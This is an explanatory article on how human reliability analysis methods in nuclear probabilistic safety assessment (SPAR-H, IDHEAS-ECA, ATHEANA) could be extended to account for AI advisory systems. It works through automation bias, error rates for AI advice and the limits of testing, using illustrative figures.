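# Estimating AI reliability and automation bias in probabilistic safety assessment when data are missing

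## How human error becomes a number in a safety assessment

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) estimates how often a serious accident will happen at a hazardous facility. Analysts build a model of the plant, enter the failure probabilities of its pumps, valves, power supplies and people, and calculate an accident frequency, such as the expected number of damaged reactor cores per year of operation. American documents mostly call this probabilistic risk assessment. In the part of a PSA called human reliability analysis (HRA), analysts identify the human errors that could lead to an accident and estimate a probability for each.

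HRA was first developed for nuclear power. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use it to review changes to a plant's licence, judge the seriousness of inspection findings and evaluate operating events, according to *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, the NRC's 2022 manual for one of the newer methods. Other industries also use HRA. Norwegian researchers adapted a nuclear method for offshore petroleum installations as Petro-HRA, British rail analysts have their own version of a general-purpose method called HEART, and chemical plants use HRA in their risk studies.

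### One accident sequence

A pressurised water reactor transfers its heat through steam generators, large vessels in which hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water. Suppose the pumps that deliver this separate supply, the main feedwater, stop. The reactor shuts down automatically, but its fuel keeps producing heat, and the steam generators will boil dry unless a backup system, auxiliary feedwater, takes over. If the backup also fails, the operators can use feed and bleed, in which they open relief valves on the reactor's own cooling circuit and pump in cold water to replace what escapes. In this example they have to start it by hand, and the core overheats if they start too late.

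An event tree begins with the initiating event, here the loss of main feedwater, and branches at each safety function according to whether it succeeds or fails. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence. Its frequency is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of every branch along the path.

A fault tree supplies the probability for a branch. The analyst starts from a failure, such as "no auxiliary feedwater", and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose the backup has two pumps, and each fails on 1 in 100 demands (a demand is one occasion when a system or person has to act). If the failures are independent, both pumps fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Suppose also that the shared water tank is unavailable with probability 0.0001. Losing either both pumps or the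 tank disables the system, so the probability that it fails is about 0.0002.

With a loss of main feedwater once every ten years, and leaving aside equipment faults during feed and bleed itself, the sequence comes to:

0.1 per year × 0.0002 × P(operators fail to start feed and bleed)

These numbers are illustrative, but real assessments use this structure. The last term is a human error probability (HEP), the probability that a person or crew fails a defined task in a defined situation. It multiplies everything before it, so an HEP that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the frequency of this sequence wrong by the same factor.

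An HEP applies to a defined situation because the same crew might almost never miss this action with clear instruments and an hour to spare, but often miss it with five minutes and contradictory readings. HRA methods account for these differences with performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions such as time pressure or training that raise or lower an HEP.

### SPAR-H: a base rate and eight multipliers

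The simplest widely used PSF method is SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis), which Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC. It starts with a nominal HEP of 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. In *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011) explain that "diagnosis" covers all the thinking, from interpreting a confusing set of alarms to simply deciding to act, while "action" means pressing the button or turning the dial. They tell analysts to include both unless they can justify leaving one out, since operators rarely act without some thought.

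The analyst then rates eight PSFs. Each rating carries a multiplier, which the method's developers drew from earlier HRA methods and the behavioural literature. The worksheets for diagnosis at a reactor in normal operation use these values:

| PSF | Adverse ratings | Favourable ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Available time | Inadequate: HEP = 1; barely adequate: 10 | Extra: 0.1; expansive: 0.01 |
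| Stress | Extreme: 5; high: 2 | None |
| Complexity | High: 5; moderate: 2 | Obvious diagnosis: 0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low: 10 | High: 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available: 50; incomplete: 20; poor: 5 | Diagnostic or symptom-oriented: 0.5 |
| Ergonomics and human-machine interface | Missing or misleading: 50; poor: 10 | Good: 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit: HEP = 1; degraded: 5 | None |
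| Work processes | Poor: 2 | Good: 0.8 |

A nominal rating has a multiplier of 1, so it leaves the error probability unchanged. Whaley and colleagues want analysts to rate a factor as nominal unless they have enough information to judge it and it drives performance in the case at hand. They also warn against counting one difficulty twice. If a task is stressful only because it is complicated, the analyst should penalise complexity and rate stress as nominal.

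For the feed-and-bleed action, suppose the crew has enough time, good procedures and normal training. Stress is high because opening the relief valves will spill reactor coolant inside the containment building. The diagnosis is moderately complex because the crew has to conclude that neither feedwater system will return to service, but turning the switches is easy.

- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04
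- Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002
- Either one fails: 0.04 + 0.002 − (0.04 × 0.002) ≈ 0.042

The sequence frequency is then 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.042, or about 8 in 10 million per year.

Now let the steam generator level gauges be faulty and read reassuringly high. That is a "missing or misleading" interface, with a multiplier of 50. The diagnosis HEP becomes 0.01 × 2 × 2 × 50 = 2, which cannot be a probability. For such cases SPAR-H has a correction. With N for the nominal HEP and C for the product of all the multipliers:

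HEP = (N × C) / (N × (C − 1) + 1)

Here N is 0.01 and C is 200, so the HEP is 2 / 2.99, or 0.67. The formula multiplies the odds of failure by C, not the probability, so the HEP stays below 1 however large C is. Adding the small contribution from action leaves the HEP at about 0.67, and the sequence is 16 times as frequent as before.

The rule for when to apply the correction can change which problem gets the higher HEP. Read literally, the guidance from Whaley and colleagues calls for it only when the plain product exceeds 1. If an incomplete procedure, which has a multiplier of 20, replaces the misleading gauges, the plain product is 0.8 and stays uncorrected. This milder problem then gets a higher HEP than the misleading gauges, whose corrected HEP is 0.67. The original SPAR-H worksheets call for the correction whenever three or more PSFs are adverse, which lowers the HEP for the incomplete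 procedure to 0.45.

For SPAR-H, Whaley and colleagues also suggest that no single HEP should be below 0.00001. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of roughly one in a million per hour, so an HEP of one in a million would mean that a male operator of that age is about as likely to make the mistake as to die of a heart attack in a given hour. For actions after an accident has begun, they expect HEPs between 0.1 and 0.0001.

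When a sequence includes several human actions, the analyst must also judge whether the errors are independent, because only then can their HEPs simply be multiplied. A crew that has misunderstood the plant's condition may get every later action based on that misunderstanding wrong. Whaley and colleagues therefore look for a shared mindset. If the same mistaken picture of the plant persists across two actions, the analyst raises the HEP of the later one. If new information arrives between the actions and would correct that picture, the analyst treats the errors as independent.

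### IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA

IDHEAS-ECA divides the thinking more finely. The analyst picks out the critical tasks in an operator action, meaning those whose failure makes the whole action fail, and asks which of five cognitive functions each task needs: detection, understanding, decisionmaking, action execution, or coordination between teams. Each function that a task needs can fail, and each failure has its own probability. Three of the method's 20 PSFs (the manual calls them performance-influencing factors) set a base value for that probability: how familiar the scenario is, how available and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. The other 17 adjust the base value through weights, w:

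P(function fails) = base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / recovery factor

The recovery factor is 1 unless the analyst shows that the crew would have the cues and the time to catch the mistake. The analyst then combines the failures of all the functions and tasks into one probability, Pc. Pt is the probability that the action takes longer than the time available even when nobody makes a mistake. The overall HEP is 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt), so a Pc of 0.04 and a Pt of 0.01 give an HEP just under 0.05.

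The IDHEAS-ECA formula adds the weights, whereas SPAR-H multiplies them. Three factors of 2, 2 and 50 multiply to 200 but combine to only 52 under the IDHEAS-ECA rule, so the same ratings and weights can give answers that differ by a factor of about four. For *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023) reviewed the older methods and interviewed eight of their developers and researchers to find the justification for such choices. The developers had no strong views and mostly attributed multiplication to historical convention. Experiments on combined factors, such as heat together with noise, tend to support addition, though many of the studies covered only one or two factors at a time.

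ATHEANA, A Technique for Human Event Analysis, starts from the situation instead of the task. NRC (2000) published the version that sets out its search procedure. Analysts write down a base case, which describes how the plant and crew should behave after a given initiating event, and then look for deviations that would make a harmful action seem right to a competent operator. In ATHEANA, such a combination of plant conditions and PSFs is called an error-forcing context. The classic example is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing coolant, but a panel light suggested that the valve had closed and a level gauge suggested that the system held too much water. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, which was reasonable given what they could see.

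To calculate each context's contribution to the HEP, analysts multiply the probability that the context arises by the probability of the unsafe action in that context and the probability that nobody corrects the action in time. If a gauge is faulty with a probability of 0.01, the crew takes the wrong action half the time when it is, and they fail to recover 40% of the time after that, the context would add 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.002 to the HEP. ATHEANA has no table of multipliers for these figures, so analysts obtain them from experts. In a 1999 letter, an NRC advisory committee criticized the method's central concept, the error-forcing context. It noted that the ATHEANA report defined such a context as one that makes error likely, yet elsewhere allowed for contexts too weak to raise the likelihood at all.

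### AI advice in the control room

An AI advisory system recommends a diagnosis or an action to an operator, who makes the decision. In the feedwater accident, such a system might read several hundred plant signals, display "loss of all feedwater" as the probable diagnosis and recommend starting feed and bleed. If it is right, it could save the crew several minutes of working through indications when they have little time to act.

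Suppose the crew has started feed and bleed, water is going in, and the system wrongly recommends stopping the injection pumps because it interprets a high level reading as a sign that the cooling circuit is too full. Temperature and pressure gauges on the same panel show that the reactor still needs the water. An operator who checks them will reject the advice. Stopping the pumps without looking at the gauges would be an example of automation bias, which means relying on automated output in place of one's own checking. Taking a wrong action because of the output is an error of commission. Automation bias can also cause an error of omission, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation did not point it out. For example, a crew might let the steam generators boil dry because the advisory display never flagged the falling level, even though the ordinary gauges showed it.

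Human reliability analysis (HRA) has used the terms omission and commission for much longer than research on automation bias has, and more broadly. In HRA, an omission is any required action the crew leaves out, and a commission is any wrong action it takes, whatever the cause. Automation bias is one possible cause of either.

The tables used in a PSA have no entry for AI advice, which is not among the eight PSFs in SPAR-H or the 20 in IDHEAS-ECA. An analyst could argue that the existing factors are broad enough to cover it. The NRC's IDHEAS-ECA manual describes the method as technology neutral, and its factors include the reliability of information and the quality of the interface. In SPAR-H, the ergonomics factor explicitly includes computer software. The fitness-for-duty factor mentions overconfidence, but only operators' overconfidence in their own abilities, not in a machine.

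The ergonomics factor fits the example poorly because the worksheet allows only one rating for the advisory system. The good rating fits demands where the system's advice is right, and the misleading rating fits those where it is wrong. If the analyst rates the system as good, the diagnosis HEP halves to 0.02 and the HEP for the whole action is 0.022. If the analyst rates it as misleading, the HEP for the whole action is 0.67, about thirty times as high. The multiplier of 50 for a misleading interface also may not apply here. SPAR-H's developers meant it for instruments that are missing or give false readings, whereas an operator with wrong advice on one screen may have correct readings on the next. A better estimate would require knowing how often the advice is wrong and how often operators act on it when it is.

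## The quantities that AI advice adds to the model

An analyst who adds an AI advisory system to a human action in a PSA needs three new probabilities:

- w, the AI error probability: the probability that the advice is wrong for a given kind of task.
- f, wrong-advice acceptance: the probability that the operator acts on the advice, given that it is wrong.
- r, correct-advice rejection: the probability that the operator rejects the advice, given that it is correct.

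The calculation also uses h, the HEP for the same task without AI, which an ordinary HRA already provides. (The weights w₁ and w₂ in IDHEAS-ECA are unrelated to w.) Automation bias raises f. None of the three new probabilities (w, f and r) has an established value, so the values below are invented to illustrate the calculation.

### New failure events

*Human Reliability Analysis*, a page in a set of online notes on AI in nuclear operations, lists three operator failures that a conventional HRA leaves out: following wrong advice, rejecting correct advice, and accepting fabricated information as fact. Fabrication is a particular problem with language models, which sometimes produce false statements that sound true.

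Where fabricated content belongs in the model depends on the error it causes. If it leads to a wrong recommendation that the operator follows, the model already includes that failure as following wrong advice, and a separate event would count it twice. But a recommendation can be right while part of its explanation is false. Suppose the system correctly recommends feed and bleed but adds that field staff have tried and failed to restart an auxiliary feedwater pump, when nobody has tried. The crew starts feed and bleed on time but may give up on a pump that would have worked. The analyst has to model that error in the later action, restarting the pump.

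A system can also fail to flag a problem. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes how people come to treat the absence of a warning from an automated system as a sign that nothing is wrong. Stein is writing about experts who review safety documents, but a control-room crew could make the same mistake. The model can include this case by counting a missed warning as wrong advice; f is then the probability that the crew misses the problem too.

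### Four paths through the event tree

*PSA Integration*, from the same notes, adds two branch points to the event tree, which together make four paths. One is whether the advice is correct, and the other is whether the operator follows it.

| Advice | Operator | Probability of the path | Probability of failure on the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Follows | w·f | 1 |
| Wrong | Rejects | w(1 − f) | h |
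| Correct | Follows | (1 − w)(1 − r) | 0 |
| Correct | Rejects | (1 − w)r | h |

*PSA Integration* counts the path with wrong, rejected advice as a success. That is too generous, because an operator who turns down wrong advice still has to find the right action. The table therefore gives that operator the same failure probability as one who never had any advice. Multiplying along each path and adding up gives:

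P(fail) = w·f + w(1 − f)·h + (1 − w)·r·h

If h = 0.01, f = 0.3, r = 0.1 and the advice is wrong on 5% of demands, the three terms are 0.015, 0.00035 and 0.00095, which add up to about 0.016. The crew's unaided HEP is 0.01, so the crew would do better without the AI. If the advice is wrong on 1% of demands, the total falls to about 0.004, and the AI removes more than half of the failures.

Setting P(fail) equal to h and solving for w gives the break-even point:

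w = h(1 − r) / [f + h(1 − f − r)]

With these values, the break-even w is 0.009 / 0.306, or about 0.029. Advice that is wrong more often than that does more harm than good. When h is small, the break-even w is roughly h(1 − r)/f, so it depends on the crew as much as on the software. Advice must be very reliable to help a crew that rarely fails. Halving f roughly doubles the break-even w. If crews accepted every piece of wrong advice, it would be about 0.009.

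The formula is much less sensitive to r than to f. At w = 0.05, doubling f to 0.6 raises the failure probability from 0.016 to 0.031, whereas doubling r to 0.2 adds only about 0.001. This is because the formula assumes that following wrong advice always causes failure, while rejecting correct advice leaves the operator with the same chance of failure as having no advice. *PSA Integration* reports a preliminary sensitivity analysis in which AI reliability and automation bias also dominate the uncertainty, though the notes describe all their HRA values as illustrative.

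Bye (2026) remarks in *AI and Operational Boundaries* that AI engineers may talk about answers that are correct 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. An advisory system can be useful at a far higher error rate because a person decides whether to act, but 94% may still be too low. With w = 0.06, the example HEP nearly doubles, from 0.01 to 0.019. For the feed-and-bleed action, the same system with the same f and r would instead cut the HEP from 0.042 unaided to 0.024.

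### What the formula assumes

The model assumes that an operator who follows correct advice always succeeds, but the operator might still turn the wrong switch. Adding SPAR-H's nominal action HEP of 0.001 to that path raises the result for w = 0.01 slightly, from 0.0041 to 0.0050.

The formula also assumes that following wrong advice always causes failure, but crews sometimes notice a mistake and reverse it in time. If they failed to do so in 40% of cases, the result for w = 0.05 would fall from 0.016 to 0.007, and the AI would be an improvement. An analyst who adds a factor for recovery must check that f does not already include it, because an experiment that counts only uncorrected errors measures acceptance and recovery together.

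The weakest assumption is that an operator who rejects advice fails with probability h, as they would without advice. Operators don't reject advice at random, because someone who has misread the plant is likely both to find correct advice implausible and to fail.

In the extreme case, the 1% of demands on which the example's unaided crews fail are all demands on which they would also reject correct advice. Since crews reject correct advice 10% of the time, a tenth of those who reject it would fail, instead of one in a hundred. At w = 0.01, the total failure probability becomes about 0.013, which is worse than having no AI. Correct advice prevents no failures, because the crews who need it reject it, and wrong advice still causes some. The true figure is probably between 0.004 and 0.013, but finding it would take data on who rejects advice as well as how often.

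### Proposed performance-shaping factors

*Performance Shaping Factors*, also from the online notes, proposes four new PSFs for work with AI. The last column here relates each one to the formula.

| Proposed PSF | Meaning | Where it enters the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI reliability | Probability that the advice is correct for this type of task | Equals 1 − w |
| Trust calibration | How closely the operator's trust matches the system's actual reliability | Too much trust raises f; too little raises r |
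| Communication quality | How clear and specific the output is | f and r |
| Specificity of advice | Whether the system recommends a definite action or makes a general observation | Mainly f |

The page has no measured value for any of these quantities. *Report 5*, a summary in the same notes, states that no data from AI evaluations in the nuclear field existed as of April 2026.

AI reliability belongs on a branch of the event tree, because the advice on any one demand is either right or wrong, and w is the fraction of demands on which it is wrong. It doesn't fit well in this list because it isn't a condition that the crew works under.

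Trust calibration is closer to an ordinary PSF. Bye distinguishes trustworthiness, a property of the system, from trust, an attitude of the user. Trust is miscalibrated, in Bye's terms, when a user trusts a system that gives wrong answers or distrusts one that is always right. In the formula, trustworthiness determines w, while trust affects f and r. A warning that makes operators generally more suspicious would lower f but raise r. Lowering both requires a way for operators to tell good advice from bad, such as a display that puts the relevant gauge readings next to the recommendation.

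*Performance Shaping Factors* argues that a wrong but specific recommendation is more dangerous than a vague one. This is plausible, since "stop the injection pumps" gives the operator something to do and "coolant level appears high" does not. But the paper also defines communication quality partly by how specific the output is, so an analyst who used both factors could penalise the same feature twice.

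### Why one AI multiplier is not enough

The notes' page on *SPAR-H* suggests adding AI reliability and trust calibration as two more multipliers. But a multiplier scales the unaided HEP by a fixed ratio, and the largest term in the formula, w·f, doesn't contain the unaided HEP. The table below varies only the difficulty of the task, with the AI and the operators' reliance on it fixed at w = 0.05, f = 0.3 and r = 0.1.

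| Unaided HEP (h) | HEP with AI | Multiplier this implies | Break-even w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.015 | 15 | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.016 | 1.6 | 0.029 |
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The same system makes an easy task 15 times as likely to fail but removes almost three-quarters of the failures on a hard one, so no single multiplier can represent both effects. An analyst who applied a multiplier derived from difficult diagnoses to routine actions would conclude that the AI reduces failures there when it increases them.

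Multipliers can also lead to double counting if an analyst includes the same AI effect in more than one factor. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that most HRA methods already have places where AI could go. An analyst could treat it as part of ergonomics, task complexity or training. A teamwork factor might also suit it if people come to regard the system more as a colleague than as software. Skogstad and colleagues would still prefer new task types and factors, because nobody had AI in mind when setting the existing values.

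Suppose an analyst rates the interface as good because of its advisory display and halves the human error probability (HEP) for diagnosis, then halves it again because the AI is reliable. The HEP falls to a quarter of its original value because the analyst has counted one benefit twice. A trust-calibration multiplier adds to the overlap, because its definition already includes the system's reliability. If a software update makes the AI less reliable and operators trust it as much as before, the ratings for reliability and trust calibration both get worse.

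A better way to use SPAR-H is to fill in the worksheet twice, once for correct advice and once for wrong advice, and weight the two results by 1 − w and w. In the feed-and-bleed example, the HEP is 0.022 with the interface rated good (correct advice) and 0.67 with it rated misleading (wrong advice). With w = 0.05, the combined HEP is 0.95 × 0.022 + 0.05 × 0.67, or about 0.054, compared with 0.042 for the crew without AI. With w = 0.01, it is about 0.028. These results still depend on a multiplier meant for misleading instruments, but the analyst can now see how much that multiplier contributes.

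### Extending IDHEAS-ECA and ATHEANA

Bye doubts that AI support systems introduce failure modes that other automation does not. In Bye's view, HRA depends on the operator's role in relation to the technology, so methods that start from the human can still deal with AI support. The event tree partly supports this view, since its four paths would be the same for a rule-based advisory system from the 1980s. However, describing a failure with an existing method does not give its probability.

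The notes' page on *IDHEAS-ECA* assigns four AI-related failures to the method's cognitive functions:

- Detection: after many low-value messages, the operator stops paying attention to the system and misses an important one.
- Understanding: the operator is mistaken about the system's operating mode, the information it is using or how confident it is.
- Decisionmaking: the operator follows a wrong recommendation without checking it.
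- Teamwork: the operator and the system disagree, and the operator accepts or dismisses the advice without finding out why.

The page treats the AI as a member of the crew and regards the teamwork function as the natural place for it. But IDHEAS-ECA has no such function. Its fifth function is coordination between teams, for example between the control room and operators elsewhere in the plant, and the NRC manual explicitly excludes interaction within a crew. Failing to resolve a disagreement with an advisory system would therefore come under understanding or decisionmaking. (The page also gives the wrong report number for the method, which is NUREG-2256.)

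IDHEAS-ECA gives base HEPs for two similar situations. If key information is misleading or inaccurate, the base HEP is 0.3 each for understanding and decisionmaking. If pieces of key information conflict, it is 0.05 each. Wrong advice next to correct gauges could fall under either description. When both functions apply and there are no other factors, the failure probability is 0.51 with the "misleading" values and about 0.10 with the "conflicting" ones. This fivefold difference comes entirely from how the analyst classifies the situation, and neither figure is a measurement of f.

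The NRC manual also has a weight of 30 for procedures that don't tell staff to look for confirming data when the data may mislead them. An operator who has AI advice and no instruction to check it against the gauges is in a similar position. The manual uses placeholder weights of 1.1 or 1.2 where research shows that a condition does harm but gives no usable error rates. Giving AI advice a placeholder weight would raise the HEP by 10% or 20%, and a reader of the assessment could easily mistake that for evidence that AI advice hardly matters.

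ATHEANA is well suited to finding situations where AI advice is dangerous. *Report 5* proposes a new type of error-forcing context, in which an AI recommendation makes the wrong action look right. An analyst would search for plant conditions that could cause the software to give wrong advice, such as a faulty sensor or a combination of failures missing from its training data, and then identify what other information the crew would see.

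In the earlier example, a high level reading led the system to recommend stopping the injection pumps. Suppose that reading occurs on 1 in 100 demands, the system then gives the wrong recommendation 80% of the time, crews follow it half the time, and 40% of the crews that follow it fail to correct the mistake. This context adds 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.0016 to the HEP. The analyst can use a different acceptance probability for each context, which is an advantage over a single average f, but each context needs its own estimates.

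### When the errors are not independent

SPAR-H has five levels of dependency between successive human actions, from zero to complete. At the "high" level, an HEP of 0.01 for the later action becomes (1 + 0.01)/2, or about 0.5. According to the notes' *SPAR-H* page, this scale links one human action to the next and does not account for advice given between them. With AI advice, the chance of an error depends on whether the previous action was right, whether the current advice is right and how the operator responds to it.

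Suppose a crew receives advice on two actions in a row, with w = 0.05 and f = 0.3 for each. If the two actions are independent, the probability that the crew follows wrong advice both times is 0.015 × 0.015, or about 0.0002. But the software may base both recommendations on the same mistaken diagnosis. If wrong advice on the first action guarantees wrong advice on the second, and a crew that accepted the first recommendation accepts the second 90% of the time, the probability is 0.015 × 0.9 = 0.0135, which is 60 times as high. Dependence could also make a crew less likely to follow later wrong advice, since a crew that has just caught the system in an error will probably be warier of its next recommendation.

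The advice and the operator's own judgement are not independent either, because both draw on the same plant data. Suppose a gauge is faulty on one demand in ten. The system gives wrong advice on 10% of those demands and never on the others, so w is still 0.01 overall. Let the unaided HEP be 0.091 with the faulty gauge and 0.001 without it, which averages 0.01. If f and r stay at 0.3 and 0.1, the HEP with AI is about 0.0045, close to the simple formula's 0.0041. But the crew might use the same faulty gauge to check the advice. If f rises to 0.8 on those demands, the HEP is 0.0091, so the AI gives almost no benefit over the unaided 0.01. An analyst who estimated f from tests with working gauges would miss this increase in f.

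The NRC's newer guidance on dependency is *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021). *Research Information Letter Report* (NRC, 2025), a request for public comment on that guidance, describes dependency as the effect of a failed human action on later human actions. A wrong recommendation from software isn't a human action, so the analyst would have to add it to the model separately.

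One way to do so is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each. The probability that the crew accepts advice could then depend on whether the advice is right, whether the gauges are working and whether the crew accepted the previous recommendation. This captures the dependence in both examples, but it requires eight acceptance probabilities, while the simple formula requires only f and r.

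In *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, Lee, Kim and Seong (2008) used such a network to model the operator's cognitive process and estimate the effect of an advisory system in a nuclear control room. More recently, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, Al Douri and Jafarli applied HRA and a Bayesian network to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX. The parallel is only partial, because the aircraft's software moved the controls itself instead of advising the pilots.

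### A 2026 project on trust in AI-driven maintenance

Bui, Khalid and colleagues at the University of Illinois are adding two factors to IDHEAS-ECA: how transparent the AI is and how much the operator trusts it (*Next-Generation Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, 2026). They are applying this to predictive maintenance. A digital twin, a computer model kept up to date with data from the real equipment, predicts how cracks will develop in a plant's pipes and recommends a maintenance strategy. Maintenance staff then decide what to do.

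Bui and colleagues have designed experiments to obtain weights for the two factors, in which people work with a reactor simulator connected to the digital twin. They plan to measure error rates at different levels of trust and transparency, but have not yet reported any results. Even good results would need to be applied cautiously to a control room. Bye expects human oversight to be easier in maintenance, where people have more time to think through a recommendation, although a maintenance error can also go unnoticed until an accident.

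The measured weight will also depend on how often the advice in the trials is wrong. An IDHEAS-ECA weight is the error rate under a given condition divided by the error rate without it. With h = 0.01, f = 0.3 and r = 0.1, participants who received wrong advice in 10% of trials would make errors in about 3% of trials, for a weight of 3. If half the trials had wrong advice, the weight would be 15, even if participants relied on the system in the same way. Experimenters have good reason to include plenty of wrong advice, because otherwise they would see too few errors to count. If they recorded the results for right and wrong advice separately, they could estimate f and r directly, and an analyst could then combine those estimates with the w of a particular system.

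## Why AI systems have no established failure probability

The AI error probability, w, has the same role in the event tree as the failure probability of a pump. Analysts get the pump's value by counting failures in service. Nobody has such a count for an AI advisory system, and a plant that started counting today would face several problems that don't arise with pumps.

### How a pump gets its failure probability

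Suppose 50 plants each have two auxiliary feedwater pumps of similar design, and staff test every pump by starting it once a month. Over five years, that makes 6,000 demands. If pumps fail to start on 60 of them, the estimate is 60 / 6,000 = 0.01 per demand, the value in the earlier feedwater example. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.008 to 0.013, so the analyst knows how far off the estimate might be. For failures that develop over time, such as a pump stopping while it runs, analysts divide by hours instead of demands.

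This works because the pumps are similar enough to pool and have been in service long enough to fail a useful number of times. Staff agree on what a failure is, since a pump either delivers the required flow or doesn't. The pump stays much the same from year to year, and the monthly start resembles the start it would have to make in an accident. Pumps can fail together, for example when a technician makes the same mistake on two of them, but service records show how often that happens.

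### Why the same count fails for AI

The nuclear industry has few AI systems to count. According to *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators, the industry adopts new technology slowly and has limited experience with AI in safety and security roles. Bye recalled in 2026 that only three years earlier nobody mentioned AI and nuclear power together.

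It is also unclear what to count as a failure. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the British regulator, explains that developers usually state the requirements for an AI system in general terms, such as "identify people in an image", and rely on the training data for the rest. If engineers could specify the right output for every input, they could probably write an ordinary program to produce it. Without a full specification, nobody can list all the ways the system might fail.

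Suppose an advisory system's log contains 1,000 recommendations. Five are plainly wrong, another 15 are right but too late to use, and another 30 are unconventional but might have worked. Depending on which of these an analyst counts as errors, w is 0.005, 0.02 or 0.05. In the earlier example, where crews without AI failed on 1% of demands, advice did more harm than good once w exceeded about 0.029, so the definition of an error could alone determine whether the system looks useful. Some errors will also never be logged. A pump that doesn't start is easy to notice, but as Adelard points out, a plausible but wrong output may show no symptoms.

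Failure counts collected before a software change are unreliable afterwards. Adelard expects almost any change to an AI system's training data, algorithm or training process to require complete revalidation, because even the order of the training examples can alter the result. An unchanged system can also get worse. If a plant replaces its sensors or changes how it operates, the incoming data may drift from the data on which the developers trained and tested the model.

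Test data may differ from real demands even on the system's first day of use. Developers often split one data set into training and test sets, so anything missing from the training set is likely to be missing from the test set too. Records from real plants contain few accidents or sensor failures, when a crew would most need advice. Simulators can supply more examples of these events, but every simulator simplifies the plant, and Adelard warns that developers have little understanding of how even small differences in the data affect a trained model.

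Finally, adding a second copy of an AI model gives little protection. Two independent pumps rarely fail together, but two copies of the same model that receive the same data will normally give the same answer, so if one is wrong on 1% of demands, the other will normally be wrong on the same ones. Developers can train the copies on different subsets of the data, but Adelard considers the effect unpredictable, and each version would need its own tests. A gap in the requirements or an error in the shared training data would still affect every version. CNSC, ONR and NRC raise the same concern about AI systems that several reactor sites share.

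### How much failure-free testing can show

Suppose a system gets through n independent demands without an error. If its true error probability is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, because any larger p would make the clean record even less likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

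| Upper bound on w | Failure-free demands needed | Time at one demand a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 29 | 1 month |
| 0.01 | 299 | 10 months |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 8 years |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 82 years |

These figures apply only if the record contains no errors. With one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and showing that w is below 1 in 10,000 takes 130 years instead of 82.

An advisory system may not need to be that reliable. About 100 failure-free demands are enough to show that w is below the break-even value of 0.029. For an easier task, on which unaided crews fail only once in 1,000 demands, the break-even value is 0.003 and the test takes about 1,000 failure-free demands. Both tests are feasible on a simulator. However, a system that is good enough can still fail the test. If its true w is 0.01, it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 demands without an error.

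The demands must also be independent and typical of real use, which is harder to achieve. A hundred runs of one scenario with slightly different starting temperatures are closer to one independent demand than to a hundred.

Updates make this worse because the bound applies only to the version tested. If the developer replaces the model every month and the plant makes one demand a day, each version receives about 30 demands before it is replaced. Even with no failures, the bound never falls below 0.095.

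Testers can instead run a stored set of cases on each new version, but someone has to judge the answers. At ten minutes each, judging 30,000 answers would take 5,000 hours, or about three working years, for every version. Stored cases also become less useful once developers have seen which ones the model got wrong and retrained it to do better, because a clean result is then weak evidence of how it will perform on cases they haven't seen.

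CNSC, ONR and NRC state that testing alone cannot provide any significant assurance of safety for most AI systems, because these systems have too many internal states. Adelard explains that testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values, such as the exact level at which an alarm should sound, because they can predict what the program will do between them. AI models, however, sometimes make errors far from any boundary that a tester would think to check.

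This is a strong objection to the claim that a set of tests has covered every case. It is weaker against the 3/n bound, which requires no assumption about what happens between the tested inputs, only that the test demands are a random sample of real ones. Drawing such a sample for a control room requires knowing how often the system will face each kind of situation.

### Why benchmark accuracy is not a failure probability

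An AI model usually gives the same output for the same input, unless its developers have built in some randomness, as in many chatbots. Its errors are therefore tied to particular inputs, and its failure probability depends on how often those inputs occur. A system's operational profile is the mix of situations it meets in real use and how often each occurs. A benchmark score reflects the benchmark's own mix, which may be quite different.

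The figures below are invented for an advisory system that reads plant gauges.

| Situation | Error probability | Share of benchmark | Share of real demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All gauges working | 0.005 | 90% | 80% |
| One faulty gauge | 0.05 | 9% | 15% |
| Combination of faults missing from the training data | 0.5 | 1% | 5% |

The system is wrong in 1.4% of benchmark cases, so the developer can correctly report an accuracy of 98.6%. The same software is wrong in 3.7% of real demands. Its error rate is therefore below the break-even value of 2.9% on the benchmark but above it in real use.

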